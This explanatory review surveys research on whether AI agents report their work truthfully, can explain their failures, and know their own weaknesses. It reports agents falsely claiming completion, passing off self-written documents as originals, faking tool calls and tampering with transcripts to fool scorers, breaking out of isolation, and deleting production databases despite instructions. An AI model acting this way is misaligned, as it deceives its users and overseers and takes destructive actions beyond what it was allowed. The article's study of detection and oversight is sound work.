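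The 1.8% is compatible with Yang and colleagues' 37.24% because they counted any unfaithful claim, including a wrong number of to-do items. Together, the figures suggest that inaccuracies in agents' reports are common but dangerous or blatant ones are rare. Agents now write a large share of all new software, so even a rate of 1.8% means many incidents.

### Tasks that cannot be finished

To test whether agents report failure, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked. In one group of tasks, the prompt told the agent that the answer was in an attached file, but the researchers had disabled every tool that could open it. On average, the agents answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did so least often, at 27.5%, and Kimi K2 most often, at 97.5%.

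Another group of tasks asked for a document that did not exist online. In 45% of these cases on average, the agent wrote the document itself, saved it under the requested name and let the user believe it was the original. GPT-5 also wrote substitute documents but always labelled them as synthetic. On the tasks with an unreadable file, however, it did not mention the problem 62.5% of the time.

All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but the effects of the instructions are more likely to last. Many prompts required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of four options, which left no obvious place to say that the file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem also lowered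 the rate, from 64–83% to 25–50%.

In *MCAIR* (October 2026), Xu, Song and colleagues reused these tasks with three small open models and found a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B falsely reported completion in 73.6% of runs with neutral instructions, and still did so in 33.1% when instructed to report limitations. Users can therefore get more truthful reports by asking an agent to state its limitations.

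Agents also claim success when nobody has tampered with the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. A program checks the apps' databases after each attempt, so the agent's wording doesn't affect whether it passes. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failed attempts ended with a claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model.

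### What the developers and METR report

Developers have begun to measure whether their own models report their work truthfully. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (reports on a model's tests and known problems) for its Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

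METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, reached a similar conclusion in a May 2026 report on the risks of frontier models. Smyth and colleagues note that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks and documented cases in which agents invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

OpenAI had already tried to correct the problem in an earlier model, o3, which made false claims about its own actions. The company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. This does not prove that the training failed, because a model may have learned to report obstacles that make a task impossible without learning to report that it stopped reading files early when nothing blocked it.

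### Why agents overstate their work

Researchers most often attribute inaccurate reports to the way developers reward models in training. A developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. If the grader checks only the final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can score as highly as finished work, and honestly admitting that the work is unfinished may score lower than either. OpenAI gave this explanation for o3, saying that its graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

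The same result could occur even if training never rewarded a false report. Smyth and colleagues point out that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. The models would then have had no chance to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. This would show only later, on a task long enough for a model to leave work undone and still report it finished.

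METR's finding about its hardest tasks fits both versions of the explanation, since a false claim saves more effort when the work is hard. But Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents looked around briefly and declared the job done. Smyth and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both suggest that rewards are to blame, but neither group tested this. A test would require training similar models under different rewards and comparing their reports.

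Some false reports look more like careless summarising. One agent in SWE-chat added four to-do items to an existing six and reported a total of 14, an error unlikely to impress anyone. Smyth and colleagues describe something similar in their proof task, where they gave a model a single flawed proof to approve. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form in its report and wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected to see. An agent may likewise summarise a long job by describing what such a job usually involves.

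Carelessness does not explain all false reports. On OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it. If agents were only losing track of a few files, these false claims would be concentrated in reviews that were nearly complete. Careless agents should also sometimes report less than they did, but these studies mostly don't measure how often that happens. Xu and colleagues, for example, deliberately left out cases in which an agent finished a task but didn't say so.

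Subagents can add errors of their own. A subagent usually returns a short summary, so the main agent may never see the tool calls behind it. If the summary is false and the main agent repeats it, the user receives a false report from an agent that had no direct evidence against it. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in Claude Opus 5, and it may partly explain why forced delegation made the Claude models' incomplete reviews more misleading. But it can't be the main cause of the OverclaimBench results, because Claude Opus 5 and the GPT and Gemini agents used no subagents in the main test and still misled users in most of their incomplete reviews.

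### What the studies show about intent

An agent can misreport a failure without meaning to hide it, even when the evidence is in its context. Guo and colleagues come closest to showing that agents know about their failures. In one of their examples, an agent's code output showed that it had found no dose for a drug, and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible justification. However, the researchers' definition of "upward deception", a term for employees hiding bad news from their superiors, requires only that a report indicate success where the transcript shows failure. They also suggest that a model may treat an error message as a minor glitch and carry on, with no aim to deceive. Xu and colleagues dropped the word "deception" for this reason, and argue that nobody can infer intent from a transcript alone.

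The admissions that Yang and colleagues collected are also weak evidence of what the agent had noticed when it wrote its report. They came after a user had objected, and often after the agent had looked at its work again, so they show that it could recognise the error once someone pointed to it. In nearly half of the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues examined, the log showed no cause.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one ground for calling a case flagrant was that the agent wrote in its reasoning that a claim was false but asserted it to the user anyway. This would count as a lie under the MASK benchmark's definition, provided that the reasoning reflected what the model "believed". But the 1.8% is not an estimate of how often agents lie, since cases could also qualify as severe because of their consequences, or because the agent had made something up without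 leaving any sign of what it believed.

### Can a second model detect false reports?

Few users will read a long transcript, but they could ask another model to read it and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani found, however, that judge models treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. They also gave credit for long, complicated sequences of actions, even when the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing. Simple statistical programs detected false claims of success reliably, but only on the benchmark that supplied their training examples.

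Giving the judge more of the transcript helps it spot false reports only a little better. Xu and colleagues showed judge models the final answer alone, the final answer with the last 30% of the transcript, or the whole transcript, and compared their suspicion ratings for pairs of one false and one faithful report. With only the final answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the false report as more suspicious in 76% to 79% of pairs, depending on which model had written the reports. With the whole transcript, that rose to 81% to 84%, and the last 30% worked about as well. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker judge, gained almost nothing from the whole transcript and did worse with it on one model's reports.

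The researchers did better with a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the agent's internal activity. It ranked 91% to 93% of pairs correctly, and its risk scores were often already higher during runs that would end in a false report. Users could not run such a probe on a commercial model because only the developer can see its internal activity. The probe may also have partly learned to recognise blocked tasks rather than false reports, since all the false reports came from blocked tasks, while many of the faithful ones came from tasks that worked normally.

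The best results come from checking a report claim by claim. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the judges in the other studies. It picks out each checkable claim, looks for relevant evidence in the transcript, and checks the claim for the kinds of error the researchers had found in real sessions. They compared FaithDetector with the same model when it was simply asked to find any unfaithful claims. Both had the same records, and neither saw the user's later objections.

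| For every 100 unfaithful claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 60 | 40 | 16 |

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code required the user to press a button. FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy, but the simple request did not. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a statement that installing some software had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file, even though the installation normally creates it.

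These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy somewhat. The same research team judged which claims were unfaithful, using the same records, so its judgments may share some of the detector's errors. The sessions also came from public projects, and the detector might perform differently on a company's private systems. Missing 13 false claims in 100 may be acceptable for a routine progress update, but the museum would still want a person to count the opened photographs before deleting the old database.

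A detector also depends on the transcript being genuine. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be running in isolation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR's investigation found that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts had tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A second model checking the agents' reports against those transcripts would have relied on evidence the agents had forged.

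## When a model explains why it failed, is the explanation true?

When users discover that an agent has failed or given a false report, they often ask it why. The agent nearly always answers, usually fluently and often with an apology. Three such answers made the news in 2025 and 2026. Each contained claims that people could compare with other evidence, although in one case the company never released the most important evidence.

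### Three explanations that made the news

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change, but the agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and attributed its behaviour to panic after its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

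Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent had reported it correctly but was wrong about whether anyone could undo it. Its claim to have panicked is harder to assess, because logs could confirm that the queries came back empty but not that anything like panic followed.

A month later X briefly suspended Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform, and users asked Grok why. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok told some users X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Its other explanations included technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and incorrect answers that users had flagged. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Gizmodo (2025) reported that X referred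 only to "inappropriate posts".

X never published a detailed reason, so outsiders can't tell which of Grok's answers was closest to the truth. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, but his remark about Grok is plausible. People or other systems made the decision outside Grok's conversations, so Grok could know the reason only if someone had supplied it.

The third case is the best documented. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked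 the agent why it had deleted the database and published its reply, which he called a confession, in a post that had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month.

The agent quoted a rule against guessing and added, "that's exactly what I did". It listed several things it had failed to check and said it had violated every principle it was given. Railway, the company that hosted the database, later published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found an access token (a kind of digital key) on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, which held the live data. Railway recovered the database.

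### Retelling the record and stating the cause

A model can accurately recount what happened by reading its context. The PocketOS agent could look up its instructions and the commands it had run, and the museum's agent could have looked up the time-out message. Explaining why a model acted as it did is a different task, because the context may not contain the cause.

When someone asks a model why it did something, the model produces the explanation in a new computation that starts from the text so far, including the action it has to explain. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation isn't guaranteed to use whatever drove the original decision. The model could infer a plausible explanation from the action alone, as an outsider would.

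The PocketOS confession contains both kinds of statement. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* quotes it in full but does not include the agent's transcript.

| What the agent wrote | Could it read this in its context? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Yes, from its instructions | Crane's account agrees |
| Its rules forbade guessing and destructive git commands | Yes, if the rules were still in its context | Crane says the rules match Cursor's documentation and his project's settings |
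| It had not checked the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation | Yes, from the absence of such steps in the transcript | None published |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Only if it had written this down beforehand | The volume was in production, but nothing published confirms the guess |
| It wanted to fix a mismatch in login credentials | Only if it had written this down beforehand | Crane and Railway give similar accounts, but neither cites an independent source for the motive |
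| The deletion was irreversible | Not reliably, since this depended on Railway's systems | Railway restored the data |
| It had violated every principle it was given | Partly, by comparing its actions with its rules | Doubtful |

The first three statements recount what happened, and a reader could check all of them against the transcript. The next two describe what the agent assumed and intended before it acted. If the agent had written in its reasoning that the volume belonged to staging, the later statement would at least repeat what it wrote then. Otherwise, the statement is an inference from the outcome, which a programmer who saw the same commands might also have made.

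The agent had some reason to call the deletion irreversible. Until that week, Railway's API deleted volumes immediately with no way to undo it, whereas its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. But Railway also kept backups elsewhere, which the agent had apparently not considered. Like the Replit agent, it described a loss as final without knowing what the hosting company could recover.

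The claim to have broken every principle is the least informative part of the confession, though it attracted much of the attention. One of the rules the agent quoted concerned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent may have broken the spirit of that rule, but an accurate account would have said that the rule did not cover the deletion. The agent also wrote that it should have asked first, which is sound advice for next time but isn't evidence about why it didn't ask.

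The published confession also leaves out important causes. It does not mention the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains and which turned out to give access to everything in the account. It also does not mention that Railway's interface lacked the 48-hour delay. Railway has since added the delay, and says it will make the access level of each token clearer. Crane argued that companies should enforce limits in their own systems instead of relying on instructions to a model. Someone who took the confession as a complete diagnosis might have concluded instead that the agent needed stricter rules.

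Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relied heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. Cursor and Anthropic might have added evidence about the agent's reasoning, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either in the days after the incident (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

### Apologies for things that never happened

Much of a model's explanation can come from the wording of the request. The blog AI Weirdness demonstrated this by asking ChatGPT to explain and apologise for events that had never happened. In a new conversation, the blogger complained that ChatGPT had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had given too much weight to "superficial traits". It also apologised for advising someone to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. It added that robotic ducks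 were already helping to lead the dinosaurs away.

These prompts are obviously jokes, and ChatGPT may have been playing along. A more ordinary example is harder to dismiss. The blogger complained that ChatGPT had told her to plant radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised and explained that its advice had been generic and better suited to tomatoes or beans. This explanation is specific and makes horticultural sense, so a gardener would have had no reason to doubt it.

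A few examples can't show how often models do this, and current models may object more readily to a false premise. The demonstration also differs from the Replit and PocketOS cases, in which the agents had actually deleted data and had evidence of it in their contexts. Still, it shows that a model can give a detailed causal explanation of an event that never happened, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is true.

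Anger may have a similar effect. In *Do not yell at the language model*, an opinion piece written days after the Replit incident, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that Lemkin repeatedly accused the agent of lying and had it write an apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke infers that Lemkin kept pressing the agent until it admitted to making things up. He argues that a model continues the conversation it is in, so a conversation full of accusations tends to produce a contrite reply. He also thinks forced admissions make further mistakes more likely, because the model then continues in the role of an incompetent assistant. He did not test either claim.

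Some experiments suggest that models' reports about themselves can be inaccurate. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the framing of a situation could change models' reports of their own states, such as uncertainty, even when their functional state stayed the same. When asked directly, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also falsely confessed to traits it had not been trained to have.

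Even when a model has made a mistake, fluent self-criticism is a poor guide to how well it understands the mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge writers' ages from their answers, told them the truth and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used words such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other, yet the stereotype affected its judgments the most. Each session started afresh, so the study could not test whether a model would learn from its own diagnosis.

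A neutral question avoids some of these problems. "List the commands you ran before the deletion" asks for facts the agent can look up. "Why did you ignore my instructions?" presupposes that the agent registered the instructions and disregarded them, although it may have misread them or lost track of them. A question to Grok rested on a similar assumption after an earlier incident, in which an unauthorised change had altered its behaviour. An AI expert invited Grok to guess by asking who might have modified its instructions, and Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit.

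### Do stated reasons match real causes?

To check whether an explanation is true, researchers need to know the real cause, and the simplest way is to introduce one themselves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a typical test. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at work and judges that this was generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly" and ask again. If the judgment changes, the added word must be the cause, because nothing else changed. A faithful explanation, one that reflects the actual reason, should then mention the secrecy. If the model reverses its judgment but its explanation still describes a generous colleague, the explanation does not reflect the reason for the new judgment.

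In an influential early test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, they justified the choice with arguments about the subject and didn't mention the pattern. This reasoning was often plausible to a reader without being faithful to what had influenced the answer.

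Reasoning models raised hopes that this would change, since developers train them to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the model used them. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

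Young repeated the test on 12 newer reasoning models with publicly available weights. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, and counted only the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. The best result is much higher than those from 2025, so unfaithful reasoning is not a fixed property of language models. The rate also varied by type of hint, with models acknowledging only 53.9% of sycophancy hints, which invite them to defer to someone's opinion, and 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency.

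These tests are in one respect easier than explaining a past failure, because the model writes its reasoning before it answers and can see the hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a reason directly into the model's thinking. One inserted fragment was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Another gave hatred of humans as the reason. The planted reasoning affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose its influence, even though a truthful explanation only had to repeat text already in their reasoning.

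*What Would Falsify It?* describes two possible reasons why a model's explanation omits the planted cause. The computation behind the explanation may never have used the cause, or it may have used the cause without naming it. These look identical from outside, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to tell them apart. The tests also can't prove that an explanation is complete, since a model that mentions the planted cause may still leave out influences that nobody planted.

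Explanations can nevertheless contain information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a model would behave, first without its explanation of an earlier decision and then with it. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they reduced wrong predictions by about a third. The benefit did not grow steadily with model size, and extra reasoning added little.

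This test sets a different standard from the hint experiments. An explanation can describe the general criteria a model applies and still omit the detail that decided a particular case. The criteria may be enough for someone who wants to predict how a model will treat the next loan application. They would have been less useful to Crane, who needed to know why an agent that usually leaves databases alone had deleted one.

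### Planting a concept inside the model

If the cause of a failure is missing from the context, a model can know it directly only by consulting its own internal activity. Lindsey's concept-injection experiments test whether models can do this at all. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that these experiments have an advantage over research on human introspection, because no experimenter can set a specific internal representation in a person and then ask about it.

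Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection for any of the publicly released Claude models. Suppose a model with this record and the 20% success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 went through 1,000 trials, half of them with an injection. It would correctly report about 100 injections and raise few or no false alarms, but it would fail to identify about 400. A specific positive report would therefore be informative, but a denial would be only weak evidence that nothing had been injected. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

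Later studies used models whose internal workings outside researchers can examine. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest such models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) studied a smaller model, Gemma3-27B, before and after suppressing the internal pattern associated with refusing requests.

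| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The Qwen and Llama figures come from the most favourable injection point for each measure and exclude incoherent replies. With only 30 trials, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The studies used different settings, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The gap between noticing and naming appears in every row that reports both.

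The wrong answers support Lederman and Mahowald's view that the models were guessing the concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Macar and colleagues traced the computation and found that largely separate mechanisms handled detection and naming, which is compatible with this view. If a model explaining its own failure had only detected something odd, it would have to make up the rest of its account.

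Some apparent detections may only reflect a tendency to say yes. At one strong setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it gave either of those answers, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the effect at that setting. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the bias explained the whole effect in its small models, but allows that larger models may differ. Lindsey had checked for this bias in Claude by asking unrelated questions whose answer should be no, and found no increase in yes answers.

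*Can LLMs Introspect?* raised a more basic objection, that models may pass Lindsey's test by detecting irregularity in general. Its researchers added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections too. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when "manipulated prompt" was offered as a possible answer. The researchers conclude that success on Lindsey's test doesn't prove introspection, though they don't rule it out. As a comparison, they describe a rule that reports tampering whenever internal activity exceeds some threshold, which could be quite accurate without representing anything about the system's own thoughts.

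In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task to answer some of these criticisms. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to identify the place or answer "none". Three small models found the right place in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. Injecting random patterns of the same strength did not produce this result, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. The researchers also identified one small group of components that affected whether a model reported a change and another that helped select the place. But the models reported an injection in 11% to 37% of trials that had none, and the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal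 anomaly as a form of introspection if the model's report depends on it, so they disagree with the critics partly about what "introspection" means.

Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that evidence of an injection appeared in the middle of a model's computation and weakened before the model produced its answer. Training seems to affect these reports. Before the later stages of training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one. The finished model raised no false alarms but missed most injections. Suppressing refusal led it to report many of the injections it had missed, perhaps because developers train models to deny having thoughts.

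### From noticing to explaining

In his experiment closest to explaining a failure, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that point, it was more likely to accept the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state and not just on the text. Tampering with that state can therefore lead a model to claim an action that was not its own.

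These results count against the strongest form of the view that a model's self-explanations are only plausible text. AI Weirdness calls chatbots' apologies and self-reflections meaningless, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* considers after-the-fact explanations, based on its evidence, "a genre of plausible text generation". But Claude sometimes named an injected concept before the concept had appeared in its output, without raising false alarms. The injection should not have helped Claude name the concept if no self-report ever depended on internal activity.

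For explanations of ordinary failures, however, the sceptical view fits the evidence better. Lindsey's main prompt told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. When he simply asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies to injections suggested introspective awareness. Nobody tells a coding agent in advance what internal event to look for. If an agent falsely writes "all checked" because summaries of finished jobs tend to end that way, it is working normally, so there may also be nothing unusual to notice. Even if it noticed some influence, it would still have to work out whether that influence caused the false statement.

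People also mistake the causes of their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with an influential 1977 account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and then construct an explanation for it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars consider human introspection an elaborate illusion. The comparison makes models' errors less strange, but it doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy.

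The newest Claude models in Lindsey's tests date from 2025, and the models in the later injection studies are mostly smaller than today's leading systems. Macar and colleagues think training could greatly improve detection of injected concepts. But none of these experiments asked a model to explain a real failure, so a model that got better at detecting injected concepts might not get better at explaining why a database disappeared.

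An agent's explanation can still suggest what to test. If the museum's agent said it had written "all checked" because the summary form had no space for unfinished work, the museum could add one and rerun the job several times. Guo and colleagues made a similar change when they removed the fixed answer format from their impossible tasks, and the agents left fewer failures unreported. A similar result at the museum would support the agent's explanation, whether the agent had consulted its internal activity or made a good guess.

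## Can a model name its own weaknesses before they cause a failure?

The museum would have preferred to hear about the photograph check before the job began. If it had asked the agent in advance where it was likely to go wrong, the agent would probably have listed sensible risks, such as time-outs on large jobs, misread handwriting, and dates stated with too much confidence. But the museum needs to know where this particular agent is weak, and anyone who had read a few articles about AI could write that list, which would fit a rival company's agent about as well.

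### What a self-prediction has to beat

Suppose the museum asks the agent to predict how often it will fail at four kinds of job, and then how often AI agents in general will. The museum later runs each job many times and records the results.

| Job | Measured failure rate | Prediction for itself | Prediction for AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying records | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Reading handwriting | 20% | 30% | 35% |
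| Dating paintings | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Checking photographs | 35% | 10% | 15% |

Researchers often score such predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of +1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The agent's predictions for itself and its predictions for AI agents in general both score +0.40, because they rank the jobs in the same way. The score is therefore not evidence that the agent knows its own particular weaknesses. The agent has learned that AI systems struggle with handwriting and dates, but not that it is unusually bad at checking photographs, the weakness the museum most needed to know about.

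The agent also has to name its weaknesses more accurately than an outside observer with the same information, such as a curator reading its old logs. Only a model that beats both the general answer and the outside observer shows signs of privileged access.

Correlation ignores the overall level of the predictions. The agent in the table predicts that it will fail less often than other agents at every job. This flattering difference doesn't affect its score, so researchers have to measure the difference separately.

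### Twelve models predict their own behaviour

In September 2026 Blandfort and Pawar made both comparisons in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used nine evaluations covering demographic bias, giving in to pushback, ability in academic subjects, exploiting loopholes in a task, misuse and lying under pressure, and several kinds of misconduct by agents. They divided each evaluation into situations, such as academic subjects in the pushback evaluation.

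The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. The researchers committed to their main claims before scoring the final test.

| What the model saw | Score when asked about itself | Score of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
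| Its own measured record in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 (an outside model with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |

A model that had only a description of the situation could predict almost nothing about itself. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions couldn't show where it was weakest.

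When models saw the exact questions, the two kinds of question effectively tied (+0.24 and +0.28, a gap small enough to be chance). The tie is still evidence against self-knowledge, because a model that knew its own habits should have done better than tie.

The outside analyst's lead is statistically clearer, though that analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, may simply be better at reading records than some of the smaller models in the study. But Blandfort and Pawar also gave models the records of other models, and found that they were no better at predicting their own behaviour from their own record than at predicting another model's behaviour from that model's record.

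The researchers then compared each model's answers with the behaviour of every model in the study. The answers matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. A user learns very little about a model from a self-description that fits other models almost as well.

After the researchers removed everything that the behaviour of other models could predict, the predictions based on exact questions still had a small correlation of +0.12 with what the models did. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it came from ordinary clues in the questions that the other models' behaviour did not reflect.

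### When a tie tells us little

The more models differ in their weaknesses, the more these ties matter. If every model did badly on law and well on geography, a model with perfect self-knowledge would give the same answer as one that knew only about AI in general. The two questions would then tie, but the tie would not be evidence for or against self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of variation in each evaluation that was specific to the individual model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r is 0.88 and c is 0.90, for example, about 4% of the variation is specific to the model.

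The actual share was about 4% in the evaluation of academic ability, 10% in the one on exploiting loopholes, and about 97% in those where agents had to follow a company's policies. The first two evaluations therefore provide little evidence about self-knowledge, much less than the policy evaluations do.

In the two policy evaluations, models that saw the test material scored +0.11 and +0.22 when asked about themselves, against −0.09 and +0.02 when asked about agents in general. This gap may not reflect self-knowledge, because the averaged answers that other models gave about *themselves* predicted the model's behaviour at +0.24 and +0.21. Asking about "you" seems to have produced a somewhat better forecast whichever model answered. The models also saw only the opening of each task, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction rather than from poor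 self-knowledge.

### The flattering bias

Asking models about "you" did consistently make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On academic ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they had fixed in advance.

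The models' direct self-reports also understated their measured rates of misbehavior, by 19 points on average and by 42 points on a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure.

A model might give such answers because it doesn't know how it behaves, or because it has learned not to admit to bad behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried to separate these explanations with a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list are true, without admitting to any particular one. The method recovered nothing where direct questions had failed. That makes ignorance more likely, though the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully exclude strategic misreporting.

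Other wordings helped a little. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour scored +0.22 from a description alone, far better than asking for a rate. A museum could use this question to decide which jobs to test first. It could also ask about AI agents in general, which yields equally accurate predictions with less flattery.

The average measured behaviour of the other models in the study was a better predictor still, at +0.53, and it didn't require asking the model anything. This only works if someone has already tested several models in the same situations. When the researchers instead tested the model on newly generated scenarios resembling the originals, the results predicted its behaviour at only +0.14. A small, improvised test can therefore be a poor guide, as self-reports can.

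On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, direct self-reports from frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from smaller models. This difference was not detectable, though the margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest improvement. Where frontier models predicted better, they predicted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own, which suggests that they had better general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

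Moran and Whiting (2026) found similar evidence in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They analysed how 20 frontier models judged their chances of correctly answering questions from six benchmarks, and found no sign that a model's confidence reflected abilities specific to that model. Ackerman did find small effects of this kind in his Delegate Game after controlling for how hard the questions looked, so the evidence on individual quiz questions is mixed.

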